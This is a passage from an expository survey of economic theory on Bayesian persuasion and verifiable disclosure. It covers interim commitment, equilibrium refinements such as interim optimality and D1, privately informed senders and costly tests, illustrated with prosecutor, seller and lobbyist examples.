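Commitment changed informativeness in the predicted direction whether or not senders could lie, but the effect was about two-thirds of the predicted size when they could and only about a quarter when they couldn't. Unravelling was nearly complete when commitment was weak. After seeing a red ball, senders who could not lie proved that it was red about 95% of the time. The feedback after each round may have helped, since Jin and colleagues found too little scepticism mainly without repeated feedback.

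Receivers understood that the announced policy mattered more when it was more likely to apply. After silence, their guesses depended strongly on it when it always applied and hardly at all when it applied only one time in five. Most guessed red once red seemed likely enough, but they still made mistakes because their personal thresholds differed from the correct one. With full commitment, the correlation between the true colour and receivers' guesses was 0.68 when senders could only prove the colour or withhold it, and 0.22 when they could say anything. With ideal Bayesian receivers, the correlations would have been 0.77 and 0.34.

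Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of the gap between 0.77 and 0.34 to commitment blindness. A sender who behaves as if she could not commit proves good news where lying is impossible and always says "red" where she can say anything, so the same mistake makes her too informative in the first case and not informative enough in the second. Receivers' mistakes cannot directly account for the gap, because the measure assumes an ideal receiver. Their excessive distrust of silence would not account for it either, since it might push senders towards proof where lying is impossible but would not make them less informative where they can say anything.

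A 2017 presentation of Fréchette and colleagues' data, earlier than the paper, shows how often this happened among fully committed senders who could only prove or withhold a ball's colour. In about half of their choices, they roughly followed the predicted policy, withholding 84% of red balls and proving 72% of blue ones. In a third, they did the reverse, proving 95% of red balls and withholding 80% of blue ones, as an uncommitted sender would. In the remaining 18%, they proved almost everything. About half of choices therefore revealed the colour almost completely to an attentive receiver, although the best policy would have led him to guess red two-thirds of the time instead of one-third.

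## What if the sender already knows the state when she commits?

A sender who already knows the state may still be able to commit to a disclosure policy, which is called interim commitment. A prosecutor who knows whether the defendant is guilty might order a forensic test whose error rates are public and whose result she can't alter. A carmaker that knows its car's weaknesses can still choose which features an outside laboratory will test. Interim commitment gives the sender more options than an evidence game does, because she can choose a policy under which two states produce the same message only some of the time. But since she knows the state, she no longer has a reason to judge a policy by its average result over all states.

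### Why the choice becomes a game

Koessler and Skreta (2023) study this case in *Informed Information Design*. The case differs from ex ante commitment only in that the sender learns the state before she publicly chooses a policy, rather than after.

An informed sender's objective depends on the state, so we can treat her as a different type in each state. Let W(ω) be the expected payoff that a policy gives to type ω. The types may rank policies differently.

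In Koessler and Skreta's version of the prosecutor example, one defendant in six is guilty. The judge acquits if the probability of guilt is below 1/3, imposes 20 years if it is at least 1/3 but below 2/3, and imposes 30 years if it is at least 2/3. The prosecutor's payoff is the sentence in decades. If she committed before learning anything, she would pool all the guilty defendants with two-fifths of the innocent ones, which makes the probability of guilt in the pool exactly 1/3. Everyone in the pool would get 20 years. But a prosecutor who already knows that the defendant is guilty would rather reveal it and get 30 years, while one who knows that the defendant is innocent prefers the pool.

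The choice of policy can therefore itself reveal what the sender knows. If only prosecutors with guilty defendants ordered a fully revealing test, the judge would infer guilt from the order before seeing the result. In Koessler and Skreta's example, customers revise their opinion of a product because the seller chose tests that were unlikely to uncover its defects.

In equilibrium, however, we can assume that all types choose the same policy. If they chose different ones, the receiver could learn from both the choice and the message. A single policy could put all of that information into its messages, and if every type chose it, the receiver would end up with the same beliefs as before. Roger Myerson called this the inscrutability principle in his 1983 work on informed principals. The principle doesn't determine what the receiver would believe if he saw a different policy.

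### Beliefs after an unexpected choice

A perfect Bayesian equilibrium specifies a response to every policy that the sender might have chosen. A policy that gives payoffs W(ω) is such an equilibrium if two conditions hold:

- The receiver responds optimally to its messages, starting from the prior.
- For every other policy, there is a belief q about the sender's type, and a response to that policy's messages that is optimal given q, such that no type gets more than W(ω).

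The belief q is "off-path", meaning the receiver holds it only after a choice the sender was expected never to make. Bayes' rule does not determine q, because that choice had probability zero.

In the prosecutor example, if the prosecutor makes an unexpected choice, the judge can believe that the defendant is innocent. He then acquits, and the prosecutor gets 0, her lowest payoff. Koessler and Skreta conclude that every policy is an equilibrium. In one of these equilibria, the prosecutor says nothing and the judge acquits everyone, so the prosecutor gets 0 even when she knows that the defendant is guilty.

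In this equilibrium, she doesn't order a fully revealing test for a guilty defendant because the judge could acquit even after the test showed guilt. He would take the order to mean that the defendant was innocent, so he would think a guilty result impossible, and applying Bayes' rule to one would mean dividing zero by zero. Koessler and Skreta's definition requires his plan to be optimal only given his initial belief q. What he plans to do after a message that has probability zero under q doesn't affect his expected utility, so the definition lets him ignore the evidence.

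In *Interim Bayesian Persuasion* (Perez-Richet 2014), the sender is a high or a low type and wants a receiver to validate her, while the receiver wants to validate only high types. The paper assumes that if only one type could have sent a message, the receiver believes he faces that type, even if he had ruled it out after seeing her choice of policy. A high type can therefore secure validation by choosing a fully revealing policy, so if one is available, she is validated with certainty in every equilibrium. The equilibria differ only in how often the low type is also validated, which ranges from never, under full disclosure, to as often as the receiver will tolerate, under the policy that is best ex ante.

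Perez-Richet's rule is more convincing when evidence is conclusive, since a judge who has seen proof of guilt has no good reason to keep believing in innocence. In a later paper, *Informed communication equilibrium* (2026), Koessler and Skreta themselves describe verifiable information as something that players cannot credibly ignore. But the rule gives no protection if the evidence is even slightly inconclusive. If a test wrongly implicates one innocent defendant in a million, a judge who is certain of innocence may remain certain after a "guilty" result, because an innocent defendant could have produced it. Perez-Richet shows that the high type can count on a chance of validation equal to the highest probability with which any available policy would prove her type. If the best test yields conclusive proof for 70% of high types, her chance of validation is at least 70%.

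### Interim optimality

Koessler and Skreta restrict the equilibria in another way. They call a policy with payoffs W(ω) interim optimal if there is no other policy ν and belief q such that

W_ν(ω) > W(ω) for every state ω with q(ω) > 0,

where W_ν(ω) is the payoff that ν gives to type ω when the receiver starts from belief q and responds optimally. In other words, no group of types can propose another policy that would make all of them better off if the receiver attributed it to that group. A belief is credible, in Koessler and Skreta's sense, if it suspects only types who would gain.

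Every type therefore gets at least what she would get under full disclosure. If W(ω) were below v(ω), type ω could propose to reveal the state, and the belief that the proposal came from her would be credible. So the equilibrium in which the judge acquits everyone is not interim optimal.

The requirement is demanding because the group can choose any credible belief and, if the receiver has several optimal responses, whichever response the group prefers. Even so, Koessler and Skreta prove that at least one policy always meets it when there are finitely many states and actions and any number of receivers. They show that a policy is interim optimal if it is a neutral optimum, an older concept that Myerson defined by axioms and proved always to exist.

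They also prove that every interim optimal policy is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Suppose the sender considers switching from such a policy to another, ν. Imagine a game in which a fictitious player picks the state to maximise the sender's gain from the switch, while the receiver responds to the messages of ν. The game is finite, so it has an equilibrium. If any type gained from the switch in that equilibrium, the fictitious player would pick only types who gained, and the receiver's response would be optimal given those picks. Interim optimality rules out this combination of policy and belief. So no type gains from switching if the receiver reacts to the switch by taking the fictitious player's strategy as the belief about the state.

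This resembles the fixed-point argument for evidence games, where the receiver suspects the types who gain most from being vague. We can also choose the equilibrium of the imaginary game so that the receiver accepts any conclusive evidence. Interim optimal policies are therefore still equilibria under Perez-Richet's rule.

### Three versions of the informed prosecutor

Koessler and Skreta compare three versions of the example, which differ in the sentences available to the judge. In the first, he can only acquit or impose 20 years. The second adds the 30-year sentence. In the third, he can also order an execution, which he does if the probability of guilt exceeds a threshold above 2/3, say 0.9. The prosecutor gets nothing from an execution.

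The table gives her payoff when the defendant is guilty, her payoff when he is innocent, and the average of the two weighted by the prior of 1/6. Where several policies are interim optimal, it shows the one with the highest average.

| Judge's options | Ex ante optimum | Full disclosure | Best interim optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquittal, 20 years | 2 and 0.8, average 1 | 2 and 0, average 0.33 | 2 and 0.8, average 1 |
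| The same and 30 years | 2 and 0.8, average 1 | 3 and 0, average 0.50 | 3 and 0.3, average 0.75 |
| The same and execution | 2 and 0.8, average 1 | 0 and 0, average 0 | 3 and 0.3, average 0.75 |

With two options, the ex ante optimum is interim optimal. A prosecutor with a guilty defendant already gets the longest sentence, so only a prosecutor with an innocent defendant could gain from another policy. The judge would therefore attribute any other policy to a prosecutor with an innocent defendant, and acquit. Full disclosure is also interim optimal, as is every policy under which all the guilty are convicted. Perez-Richet's rule allows the same outcomes, although he gets them by making the judge accept proof.

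With the 30-year sentence, the ex ante optimum is not interim optimal. A prosecutor with a guilty defendant would gain by revealing the truth, so an interim optimal policy must give her 30 years. Whenever the defendant is guilty, the judge must then think that the probability of guilt is at least 2/3, so at most one innocent defendant can get 30 years for every two guilty ones. Out of 60 defendants, 10 guilty and 5 innocent ones get 30 years, whereas under the ex ante optimum 10 guilty and 20 innocent ones would get 20 years.

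Interim commitment still helps the prosecutor here. In an evidence game with the same judge, she would get only the full-disclosure average of 0.50, for the same reason as the original prosecutor. A test with a known error rate lets her add just 10% of the innocent defendants to the pool.

With execution as a fourth option, full disclosure gives the prosecutor nothing in either state, and she would do better to leave the judge with a little doubt. Suppose she proposes to say nothing and the judge's belief in guilt is 0.8. He imposes 30 years, so both types get 3, which is more than either gets from full disclosure or from the ex ante optimum, so neither of those policies is interim optimal. The interim optimal policies again give her 3 when the defendant is guilty. When he is innocent, they give her between 0.07 and 0.3. The lower limit is positive because she now needs some innocent defendants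 in the pool to keep the judge's belief at or below 0.9.

Perez-Richet's rule doesn't help her in this version. If the judge attributes every unexpected policy to a prosecutor with an innocent defendant, inconclusive evidence leads to acquittal and proof of guilt leads to execution. She gets 0 either way, so an equilibrium with that payoff survives even though the judge believes any proof he sees. Koessler and Skreta add that the usual refinements of signalling games would not remove this equilibrium either.

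The argument against the ex ante optimum in this version assumes that the judge puts the probability of guilt at 0.8. One might question that belief, since both types would want to make the proposal and only one defendant in six is guilty. Koessler and Skreta answer by adding a random label to each case. Suppose that 20 of 120 defendants are guilty and that the label marks 5 of the 100 innocent ones. A prosecutor who could prove that her defendant was either guilty or marked would be one of 25 such prosecutors, 80% of whom have guilty defendants, and all 25 would gain from the 30-year sentence. Titova and Zhang's uncommitted sender used labels in a similar way, to turn a random policy into one that she could prove.

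### When full disclosure is interim optimal

If full disclosure is ex ante optimal, its payoffs are the only interim optimal ones. Koessler and Skreta prove this using Myerson's concepts. When there are finitely many states, it also follows from the belief test for full disclosure.

Suppose the receiver attributes some other policy to a group of types and holds belief q about them. Because full disclosure passes the test at every belief, no policy can give the group an average payoff above Σ q(ω) v(ω). At least one member therefore gets no more than v(ω), her payoff from full disclosure, and the group can't all gain. So full disclosure is interim optimal. No other payoffs are interim optimal, because every type must get at least v(ω), and the averaging argument for evidence games then applies.

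Other equilibria can also exist. Recall the seller whose quality is 1, 2, 3 or 4 and whose payoff is the square of the price. Full disclosure is ex ante optimal and gives her 7.5 on average. Under Koessler and Skreta's definition, there is also an equilibrium in which she discloses nothing and gets 6.25, because the buyer takes any other policy to mean quality 1 and ignores any proof otherwise. Perez-Richet's rule eliminates this equilibrium, since a seller of quality 4 could prove her quality and get 16. Under that rule every type can secure v(ω), so when full disclosure is ex ante optimal, every equilibrium gives each type exactly v(ω).

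Full disclosure can also be interim optimal when it is not ex ante optimal. Suppose that there is one receiver and that the sender's payoff depends only on his action. She can then get v(q) in every state by saying nothing, if he holds belief q. Koessler and Skreta show that a feasible policy is interim optimal if and only if no belief q makes v(q) greater than W(ω) for every state that q allows. Full disclosure passes if and only if

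v(q) ≤ the highest v(ω) among the states that q allows, for every belief q.

The test for ex ante optimality has the average Σ q(ω) v(ω) on the right-hand side. Here the right-hand side is the maximum instead, because a group's proposal fails if even one member has nothing to gain.

Koessler and Skreta's sufficient condition is that v is quasiconvex, which means that for any two beliefs q and q′ and any α between 0 and 1,

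v(αq + (1 − α)q′) ≤ the larger of v(q) and v(q′).

Every convex function is quasiconvex, because a weighted average of v(q) and v(q′) never exceeds the larger of them. With two states, a quasiconvex v can rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise, with any curvature. It cannot rise and then fall, as the prosecutor's payoff does when the judge can order an execution. When v is quasiconvex, the interim optimal policies are exactly the feasible ones that give every type ω at least v(ω).

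The test requires less than quasiconvexity. With two states, v passes as long as it never exceeds the higher of its values at the two certain beliefs, even if it rises and falls several times between them.

For a seller whose payoff is the square root of the price, the interim and ex ante answers are opposite. Because √m is concave, she would choose silence before learning her quality. But √m is also increasing and therefore quasiconvex, so full disclosure is interim optimal. No other policy is, because a seller of quality 4 must get at least 2, which she gets only if the buyer is always certain of her quality. The same then holds for quality 3 and so on down, so the unravelling seen in evidence games still occurs when the seller can choose random tests as well as proof.

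In an example that Koessler and Skreta take from earlier work on cheap talk, v falls before it rises. A think tank gets 1 if the government adopts reform A, 2 if it adopts reform B and 0 if it does nothing. The government adopts A if the probability of state 1 is at most 1/3, adopts B if it is at least 2/3, and otherwise does nothing. If the prior is 1/3, the best ex ante policy moves the belief to 0 or 2/3 with equal chance. The think tank then gets 2 in state 1 and 1.25 on average in state 0, compared with 2 in state 1 and 1 in state 0 under full disclosure. Neither type would lose by keeping to the ex ante optimum, so that policy is interim optimal. Full disclosure is also interim optimal.

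Koessler and Skreta find that the ex ante optimum is always interim optimal when a single receiver has two actions and the sender prefers the same one in every state. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor can therefore still convict 60% of defendants after learning who is guilty, if she can commit to a test with the right error rate.

The result extends to some cases with several receivers, such as firms whose investments complement each other. It can fail when firms would rather invest alone. In one of Koessler and Skreta's examples, a sender gains 6 in the bad state and 1 in the good state if two firms both invest, and nothing otherwise. Under her best ex ante policy, only one firm invests in the good state. She gives up her gain there because the prospect of being the sole investor makes each firm more willing to follow her recommendations, so she can get both to invest more often in the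 bad state. Once she knows that the state is good, she would rather reveal it and have both invest. Her average payoff is 0.90 under the ex ante optimum and 0.81 under the best interim optimal policy.

### A lobbyist and a politician with many options

When the receiver has more actions to choose from, the two kinds of policy can change in opposite directions. Koessler and Skreta consider a lobbyist who always wants a politician to take a higher action, though each step up is worth less to her than the last. The state is either good or bad. The politician has K actions, 0, 1/K, 2/K, ..., (K − 1)/K, and takes the highest one that does not exceed the probability he assigns to the good state.

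Before learning the state, she would want to avoid risk. Her best policy moves the politician's belief only to the nearest multiples of 1/K on either side of the prior, just enough to avoid wasting the part of his belief that falls between two steps. As K grows, this policy approaches disclosing nothing.

A lobbyist who knows that the state is good can prove it and get the top action. Every interim optimal policy must therefore give her the top action whenever the state is good, so the politician's belief must then be at least (K − 1)/K. The best such policy for her moves his belief either to 0 or to exactly (K − 1)/K. With a prior of 1/3, the policies are:

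| Number of actions | Beliefs under the ex ante optimum | Beliefs under the best interim optimal policy | Chance of the top action in the bad state under that policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 or 0.50 | 0 or 0.75 | 17% |
| 10 | 0.30 or 0.40 | 0 or 0.90 | 5.6% |
| 100 | 0.33 or 0.34 | 0 or 0.99 | 0.5% |

This leaves the lobbyist worse off on average. Suppose there are four actions and her payoff is the square root of the action. She would get 0.57 from the ex ante optimum and 0.50 from silence, but she gets only 0.38 from the best interim optimal policy and 0.29 from full disclosure. If she could make only claims she can't prove, the politician would learn nothing and she would get 0.50. Koessler and Skreta find that as the number of actions grows, for almost every prior, the lobbyist would be better off on average if she could neither prove anything nor commit to a test.

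If each step up were worth more to her than the last, the policy that moves the belief to 0 or (K − 1)/K would also be ex ante optimal, so the disagreement would disappear.

### When only silence survives

The lobbyist discloses more because she already knows the state, but knowing it may lead another sender to disclose less. Koessler and Skreta give an example with two states and two actions in which neither full disclosure nor the ex ante optimum is an equilibrium.

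| | Receiver takes a₁ | Receiver takes a₂ |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | Sender gets 3, receiver 0 | Sender gets 0, receiver 1 |
| State 0 | Sender gets 0, receiver 1 | Sender gets 1, receiver 0 |

The receiver wants a₂ in state 1 and a₁ in state 0, and the sender always wants the opposite. The prior probability of state 1 is 3/4. Full disclosure gives the sender 0 in both states. The ex ante optimal policy moves the receiver's belief in state 1 to 1/2 or 1 with equal probability, and he takes a₁ at 1/2. The sender then gets 1 on average in state 1 and 0 in state 0, so her overall average is 0.75.

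Now suppose she deviates to silence and the receiver takes a₁ with probability β. She gets 3β in state 1 and 1 − β in state 0. Compared with the ex ante optimum, she gains in state 1 if β is above 1/3 and in state 0 if β is below 1. At least one of these conditions holds for every β, so no belief of the receiver's deters both types. Full disclosure fails for the same reason.

The same calculation identifies the policies that can survive. For some β to deter both types, we need

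W(1)/3 + W(0) ≥ 1.

Suppose a policy leads to a₁ with probability x in state 1 and y in state 0. Then W(1) = 3x and W(0) = 1 − y, so the inequality requires x ≥ y. But the receiver is willing to take a₁ only if state 1 is no more likely than state 0 when he does so, which at this prior requires 3x ≤ y. Both conditions hold only if x and y are zero, so the receiver must always take a₂, as he does when the sender says nothing.

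Silence is an equilibrium because the receiver can attribute any deviation to the sender in state 1 and keep taking a₂. Silence gives the sender 0 in state 1, 1 in state 0 and 0.25 on average, a third of what she would get if she committed before learning the state. This argument doesn't depend on how the receiver treats unexpected proof, because it uses only a deviation to silence, which produces no evidence.

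The example also bears on how strict a test for informed senders should be. Myerson's core, an alternative to interim optimality, lets a group of types object to a policy only if the receiver keeps their prior relative likelihoods. In the version with an execution, this avoids the questionable belief of 0.8, and the ex ante optimum is in the core. But Koessler and Skreta show that the ex ante optimum is also in the core in the present example, although it isn't an equilibrium. Interim optimality allows more objections, so it never selects a policy that the sender would abandon.

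### When no test can prove the state

The sender may have to choose from a limited set of tests. If none of them can prove that she is the high type, Perez-Richet's rule about evidence does not apply. Any feasible test can then be chosen in equilibrium, because the receiver can attribute every other test to the low type.

Perez-Richet argues that some of these equilibria are unreasonable. Suppose the high type would do better with another test than with the equilibrium one if the receiver kept his prior belief. If the receiver attributed a switch to the high type alone, the low type would want to switch too, so he would go back to suspecting both types. At the prior, the high type still gains, so she has reason to switch, and the belief that only a low type would do so is hard to defend. Perez-Richet formalises this idea in three ways, and each selects the tests that are best for the high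 type.

The D1 refinement can select a different equilibrium. Under D1, the receiver attributes a deviation to the type who would gain from it under the wider range of responses. Perez-Richet constructs a case with two available tests in which the high type prefers one and D1 selects the other.

His selection can also make the outcome very sensitive to testing technology. Suppose that a regulator approves a product if it is more likely good than bad, and that 60% of products are good. Test scores are normally distributed around 1 for good products and −1 for bad ones, and the seller can choose any standard deviation between 1 and 5. The regulator approves a good product 88.8% of the time under the noisiest test, 88.5% under the most precise one, and less often in between. The seller of a good product therefore prefers the noisiest test, under which the regulator also approves 79% of bad products.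 If laboratories reduce the lowest possible standard deviation from 1 to 0.9, the regulator approves 90.2% of good products under the most precise test. The selected test then switches from the noisiest to the most precise, and the share of bad products approved falls to 18%.

Refinements of this kind are less effective when no type wants the receiver to know the truth. *Engagement Maximization* (2022) models a sender, such as an online platform, who cares only about how long the receiver pays attention. It points out that if the receiver responds to an unexpected policy by becoming certain of one state, he stops paying attention at once. No type can then gain from the deviation, and none would choose to prove the state.

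In Koessler and Skreta's 2026 paper, no information is verifiable. The sender chooses a communication device after learning her type, but the device's only inputs are reports from her and the others, all of whom may lie. The receivers can therefore ignore an unexpected device and act as if there were no communication. The equilibrium outcomes are those that a device could achieve and that give each type at least her payoff in some equilibrium without communication, for some belief about her type. The ex ante optimum can fail this payoff condition too.

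### When an informed sender can do what an uninformed one would

In the prosecutor example with the 30-year sentence, the ex ante optimum is an equilibrium under Koessler and Skreta's definition even though a prosecutor with a guilty defendant would prefer full disclosure. Koessler and Skreta refer to work by Andriy Zapechelnyuk for a more general form of this observation. He proves an equivalence for senders with monotone preferences, such as a seller who always wants a higher price. If the information structures are also nondegenerate, an informed sender can implement a Pareto-undominated outcome if and only if an uninformed sender can. (An outcome is Pareto-undominated if no other feasible outcome makes someone better off without making anyone worse off.)

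One direction follows from the inscrutability principle, which says that a single policy can reproduce the result of whatever the informed types choose. An uninformed sender could have chosen that policy. For the other direction, the receiver can respond to an unexpected policy by believing the state is the one the sender least wants him to believe in. If no message can rule that state out, he keeps believing in it, so every type gets her worst response and none gains by deviating.

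This last step depends on the restriction on information structures. If a fully revealing test is available and the judge must believe the result, the prosecutor will abandon the ex ante optimum whenever the defendant is guilty and a 30-year sentence is available. The equivalence also concerns only what can happen in equilibrium, and the belief that supports the ex ante optimum would support many other policies too. An informed sender therefore has the same possibilities as an uninformed one, but the equivalence gives her no reason to choose the same policy.

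## What if she knows only part of the state?

Hedlund (2017), in *Bayesian persuasion by a privately informed sender*, studies a sender who has a hint about the state but can't prove it. She then commits to a test of the state before knowing its result. For example, a software company has a better idea than its customers of how easy a new program is to use, but it may have no way to show them except a free trial. Similarly, a prosecutor may have heard an interview that no court will admit.

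Full disclosure still means revealing the state, which is different from revealing the sender's hint. The receiver may infer the hint from her choice of test and remain unsure of the state, or learn the state without learning the hint.

### A hint and a test

The state is 0 or 1, and v(q) is the sender's payoff when the receiver gives state 1 probability q. Hedlund assumes that v is continuous and strictly increasing. Events run in this order:

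1. The sender privately gets a hint, which moves her own belief in state 1 from the prior p to either μ_L or μ_H, with 0 < μ_L < p < μ_H < 1. Call her the low type in the first case and the high type in the second.
2. She publicly chooses any test of the state.
3. The receiver draws what conclusions he can about her hint from the choice, sees the result and updates again.

A test's result depends only on the state, so no test can prove the hint. The inscrutability principle therefore fails, so we can't assume that all types choose the same test.

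A fully revealing test gives type μ an expected payoff of

F(μ) = (1 − μ) v(0) + μ v(1).

This doesn't depend on what the receiver believes about her hint. Neither hint rules out a state, so the receiver, unlike Koessler and Skreta's judge, never has grounds to ignore proof. Type μ therefore gets at least F(μ) in any equilibrium.

### Separation or full disclosure

The model again needs a restriction on the receiver's beliefs after an unexpected test, and the two versions of the paper use different ones. The working paper, *Bayesian signaling* (Hedlund, 2014), uses the intuitive criterion. If one type would gain from the unexpected test if taken for the high type, but the other would still lose, the receiver must attribute the test to the first type. The 2017 version uses the D1 refinement instead.

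Both versions find that every surviving equilibrium is either separating, so that the choice of test reveals the hint, or fully disclosing, so that the result reveals the state. A fully disclosing equilibrium, in which both types reveal the state, exists if and only if

v(q) ≤ (1 − q) v(0) + q v(1) for every q,

which means that the straight line from v(0) to v(1) lies on or above v. This is the belief test for ex ante commitment, and because the prior does not appear in it, it gives the same answer for both hints.

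The condition is necessary because the receiver can't believe the sender is worse than the low type, so the low type can always get at least what she would get if he knew her hint. If the line passes below v anywhere, some vague test gives her more than F(μ_L), and she abandons full disclosure. Conversely, if the line is never below v, no test gives the high type more than F(μ_H), even when the receiver knows her type. He can attribute any other test to the low type, and then neither type gains from switching.

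In one example, v = q² and the sender's hint is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.6, so the prior is 0.45. The line from v(0) to v(1) is q, which is never below q². Both types reveal the state and get 0.3 and 0.6 in expectation. The low type would get 0.36 by staying silent if the receiver took her for the high type. But the high type would never give up 0.6 for 0.36, so the receiver attributes silence to the low type, who then gets only 0.09. In this equilibrium, the receiver learns the state but never the hint.

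If v is a straight line, the low type can use any test, because all tests give her the same average payoff. The high type must still fully reveal the state, because the low type would want to imitate her if she disclosed any less.

### Why a better hint favours a more precise test

Suppose that a type μ sender chooses some test and that the receiver holds belief β about the state before he sees the result. Her expected payoff is

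μG + (1 − μ)B,

where G is her average payoff when the state is 1 and B her average payoff when it is 0. Both depend on the test and on β, but not on her actual hint. The hint only changes how often she expects each case. A high type therefore cares more about G and a low type more about B.

Hedlund calls one test more precise than another if results that favour state 1 become more common in state 1 and rarer in state 0, and the reverse holds for results that favour state 0. Greater precision widens the gap G − B, so it raises the high type's payoff by more than the low type's, or lowers it by less. If v = √q and the receiver believes the hint was good, both types get 0.77 from silence. Moving to full disclosure lowers the high type's payoff by 0.17 and the low type's by 0.47.

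Now suppose both types choose the same vague test. Suppose also that the high type switches to another test and the receiver recognizes her as the high type. If the new test is close to the old one, both types would like to switch, since both want him to think the hint was good. If the new test reveals the state, both types get their floors, which are no higher than their equilibrium payoffs. Between these extremes, there is a test that the high type prefers to the equilibrium and the low type does not. The intuitive criterion requires the receiver to attribute this test to the high type, so the high type switches and the equilibrium fails.

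The low type might benefit more than the high type from the initial improvement in the receiver's opinion, which could offset the effect of precision. In the full proof, Hedlund therefore first constructs a test that does not favour the low type in this way and that the high type still likes.

### What the high type has to give up

In a separating equilibrium, the low type uses the test that would be best for her if the receiver knew her hint. The high type uses the test that is best for her when the receiver recognises her as the high type, among those the low type would gain nothing by copying. Hedlund proves that these two choices characterise every equilibrium that survives the intuitive criterion. There may be several such equilibria, but each type gets the same payoff in all of them.

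Let v = √q and keep the hints at 0.3 and 0.6. The line q now lies below v, so full disclosure by both types is not an equilibrium. The low type stays silent and gets √0.3 ≈ 0.548. The high type would also like to stay silent and would get 0.77 if the receiver knew her hint, but then the low type would copy her. The table shows what each type gets from a test that the receiver attributes to the high type.

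| Test | High type's payoff | Low type's payoff from copying it |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Exposes state 0 with probability 0.53 when it holds | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Proves state 1 with probability 0.88 when it holds | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Full disclosure | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The second test is a natural way to deter imitation. When the state is 0, it reveals this about 53% of the time, and otherwise it gives a pass, which leaves the receiver's belief at 0.76. The test in the third row proves state 1 in 88% of the cases where it holds, and otherwise leaves the receiver's belief at 0.15. It deters the low type equally well and leaves the high type better off, because the low type's tests would prove state 1 only half as often as the high type's.

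A bound of the kind used for ex ante commitment confirms that no test does better. Suppose that a result leaves the receiver at belief q when he takes the sender for the high type. The low type would get that result 1.75 − 1.25q times as often as the high type. Charge the high type a price k for each unit of payoff that the low type could get by copying her. A result is then worth

√q · [1 − k(1.75 − 1.25q)].

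At k = 0.345, this is never above the line 0.064 + 0.763q and touches it at q ≈ 0.15 and q = 1. The high type's results must average 0.6, so they are worth at most 0.522 after the charge. Adding back the 0.548k that the constraint allows gives an upper bound of 0.711, which equals her payoff from the third test.

The same test shows why the types can't both stay silent. Silence would give each of them √0.45, or about 0.67. The high type would gain by switching to the test that gives her 0.71, while the low type would get only 0.55 from switching, even if the receiver took her for the high type. The receiver must therefore attribute the switch to the high type.

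The receiver benefits from the high type's effort to distinguish herself. If he minimises squared error by setting his action equal to his belief, his expected loss after a good hint is 0.06 in equilibrium, compared with 0.24 when he knows the hint and she stays silent. Hedlund calls the receiver's gain an ignorance rent. If the sender could prove a good hint before choosing a test, she would want to, but the receiver would rather not hear it. An unproved claim would change nothing, since both types would claim to have the good hint.

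In general, unless the high type's equilibrium test reveals the state, she would not choose it if the receiver knew her hint. The 2014 paper shows that the equilibrium test is strictly more informative when she would have disclosed nothing to a receiver who knew her hint. The abstract of the 2017 version states this more generally, for cases where full disclosure is suboptimal.

Here, the receiver infers from silence that the sender has a bad hint, but he still gives state 1 a probability of 0.3, whereas in an evidence game he would assume the worst. After a disappointing result from the high type's test, he gives state 1 a probability of 0.15. If that probability were 0.3 or higher, the low type would copy the test.

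### More states and fewer tests

With two states, the receiver's belief is a single number, and a better hint means a higher belief. *Signaling through Bayesian persuasion* (Hedlund 2024) allows any finite number of states, with payoffs that are still continuous and rise with the receiver's belief. The paper assumes that full disclosure lowers the sender's expected payoff under every common prior, a property it calls outer concavity. The high type can then separate from the low type with a more informative test, and D1 selects the separating equilibria that lower her payoff least. This extends the result for senders like the one with v = √q, but outer concavity excludes any sender for whom full disclosure is optimal.

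*Constrained Persuasion with Private Information* (Kosenko, 2023) argues that the original result depends on a fully revealing test being available and on the receiver not being limited to a discrete set of actions. It shows that without these features, equilibria may be uninformative.

Suppose the sender with v = √q can choose only between silence and a test that is right 60% of the time in either state. If both types take the test and the receiver learns nothing from the choice, the high type gets 0.671 and the low type 0.662. The low type would gain from silence under a wider range of beliefs, so D1 attributes silence to her, and silence would give her only 0.548. Both types therefore take the test. The high type would prefer a more precise one, but none is available. The receiver doesn't learn the hint, and he learns little about the state from the result.

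The second feature matters even if every test is available. Suppose the prosecutor's hint puts the probability of guilt at 0.2 or 0.4, with equal chance, and the judge convicts at 0.5 or above. Both types of prosecutor can order the original test, which implicates every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones. The high type, whose hint is 0.4, could distinguish herself from the low type only by implicating more of the guilty, but the original test already implicates all of them. Any test she prefers must implicate more of the innocent, and the low type would prefer it even more strongly. The judge can therefore attribute such a test to the low type and acquit. Neither type then gains by switching from the original test, which still convicts 60% of defendants.

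Jiang (2024), in *Costly Persuasion by a Partially Informed Sender*, finds a continuum of such pooling equilibria under D1 when tests are free and the receiver has two actions. In each of them, the bad result proves the bad state. High types still value precision more than low types do, but they pool because they have no further way to show it.

### When tests cost money

Jiang's main model changes the preference for precision itself. The sender gets 1 if the receiver takes the action she wants, less the cost of the test. For a sender with hint μ, the cost can be written as

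μ C_g D₁ + (1 − μ) C_b D₀,

where D₁ and D₀ measure how strongly the test's results favour the true state, on average, in states 1 and 0. (Formally, each is the expected logarithm of the likelihood ratio.) Jiang derives this cost from a sender who gathers news piece by piece, paying C_g for good news and C_b for bad.

Whether good or bad news costs more depends on the setting. Bad news is expensive for a drug company that has to treat patients with existing drugs if its own fails, while good news is expensive for a start-up that pays its engineers a bonus for each feature that works.

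If good news costs more than bad news, a given test costs a high type more because she expects more good news. For example, a test that is right 80% of the time has D₁ and D₀ both equal to 0.83. With C_g = 0.4 and C_b = 0.1, it costs a sender with a hint of 0.6 about 0.23 and one with a hint of 0.3 about 0.16. With C_g = 0.1 and C_b = 0.4, the costs are about 0.18 and 0.26.

No sender reveals the state in this model, because a test that could prove either state has infinite cost. What happens to the hint depends on the two prices:

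- If good news is not too much costlier than bad, high types still have the stronger preference for precision. A single outcome survives D1. Senders for whom no test is worth its cost stay silent, and the rest all choose different tests. To deter imitation, they may use more informative tests than they would if the receiver knew their hints.
- If good news is sufficiently costlier, the preference reverses over a middle range of precision. Equilibria in which all types choose the same test may then survive D1. When they do, one of them uses a less informative test than a sender with no hint would choose.

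In the second case, a sender's private information can leave the receiver knowing less. This doesn't hurt Jiang's receiver, because he has only two actions and the sender's test leaves him just willing to take the one she wants. The lost information would hurt him if he could commit to a stricter standard of proof. Jiang also assumes that even the best hint would not persuade the receiver without a test. If the best hint could persuade him on its own, an equilibrium in which all types choose the same test would not survive D1, although some types may still pool.

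### Would she rather not have the hint?

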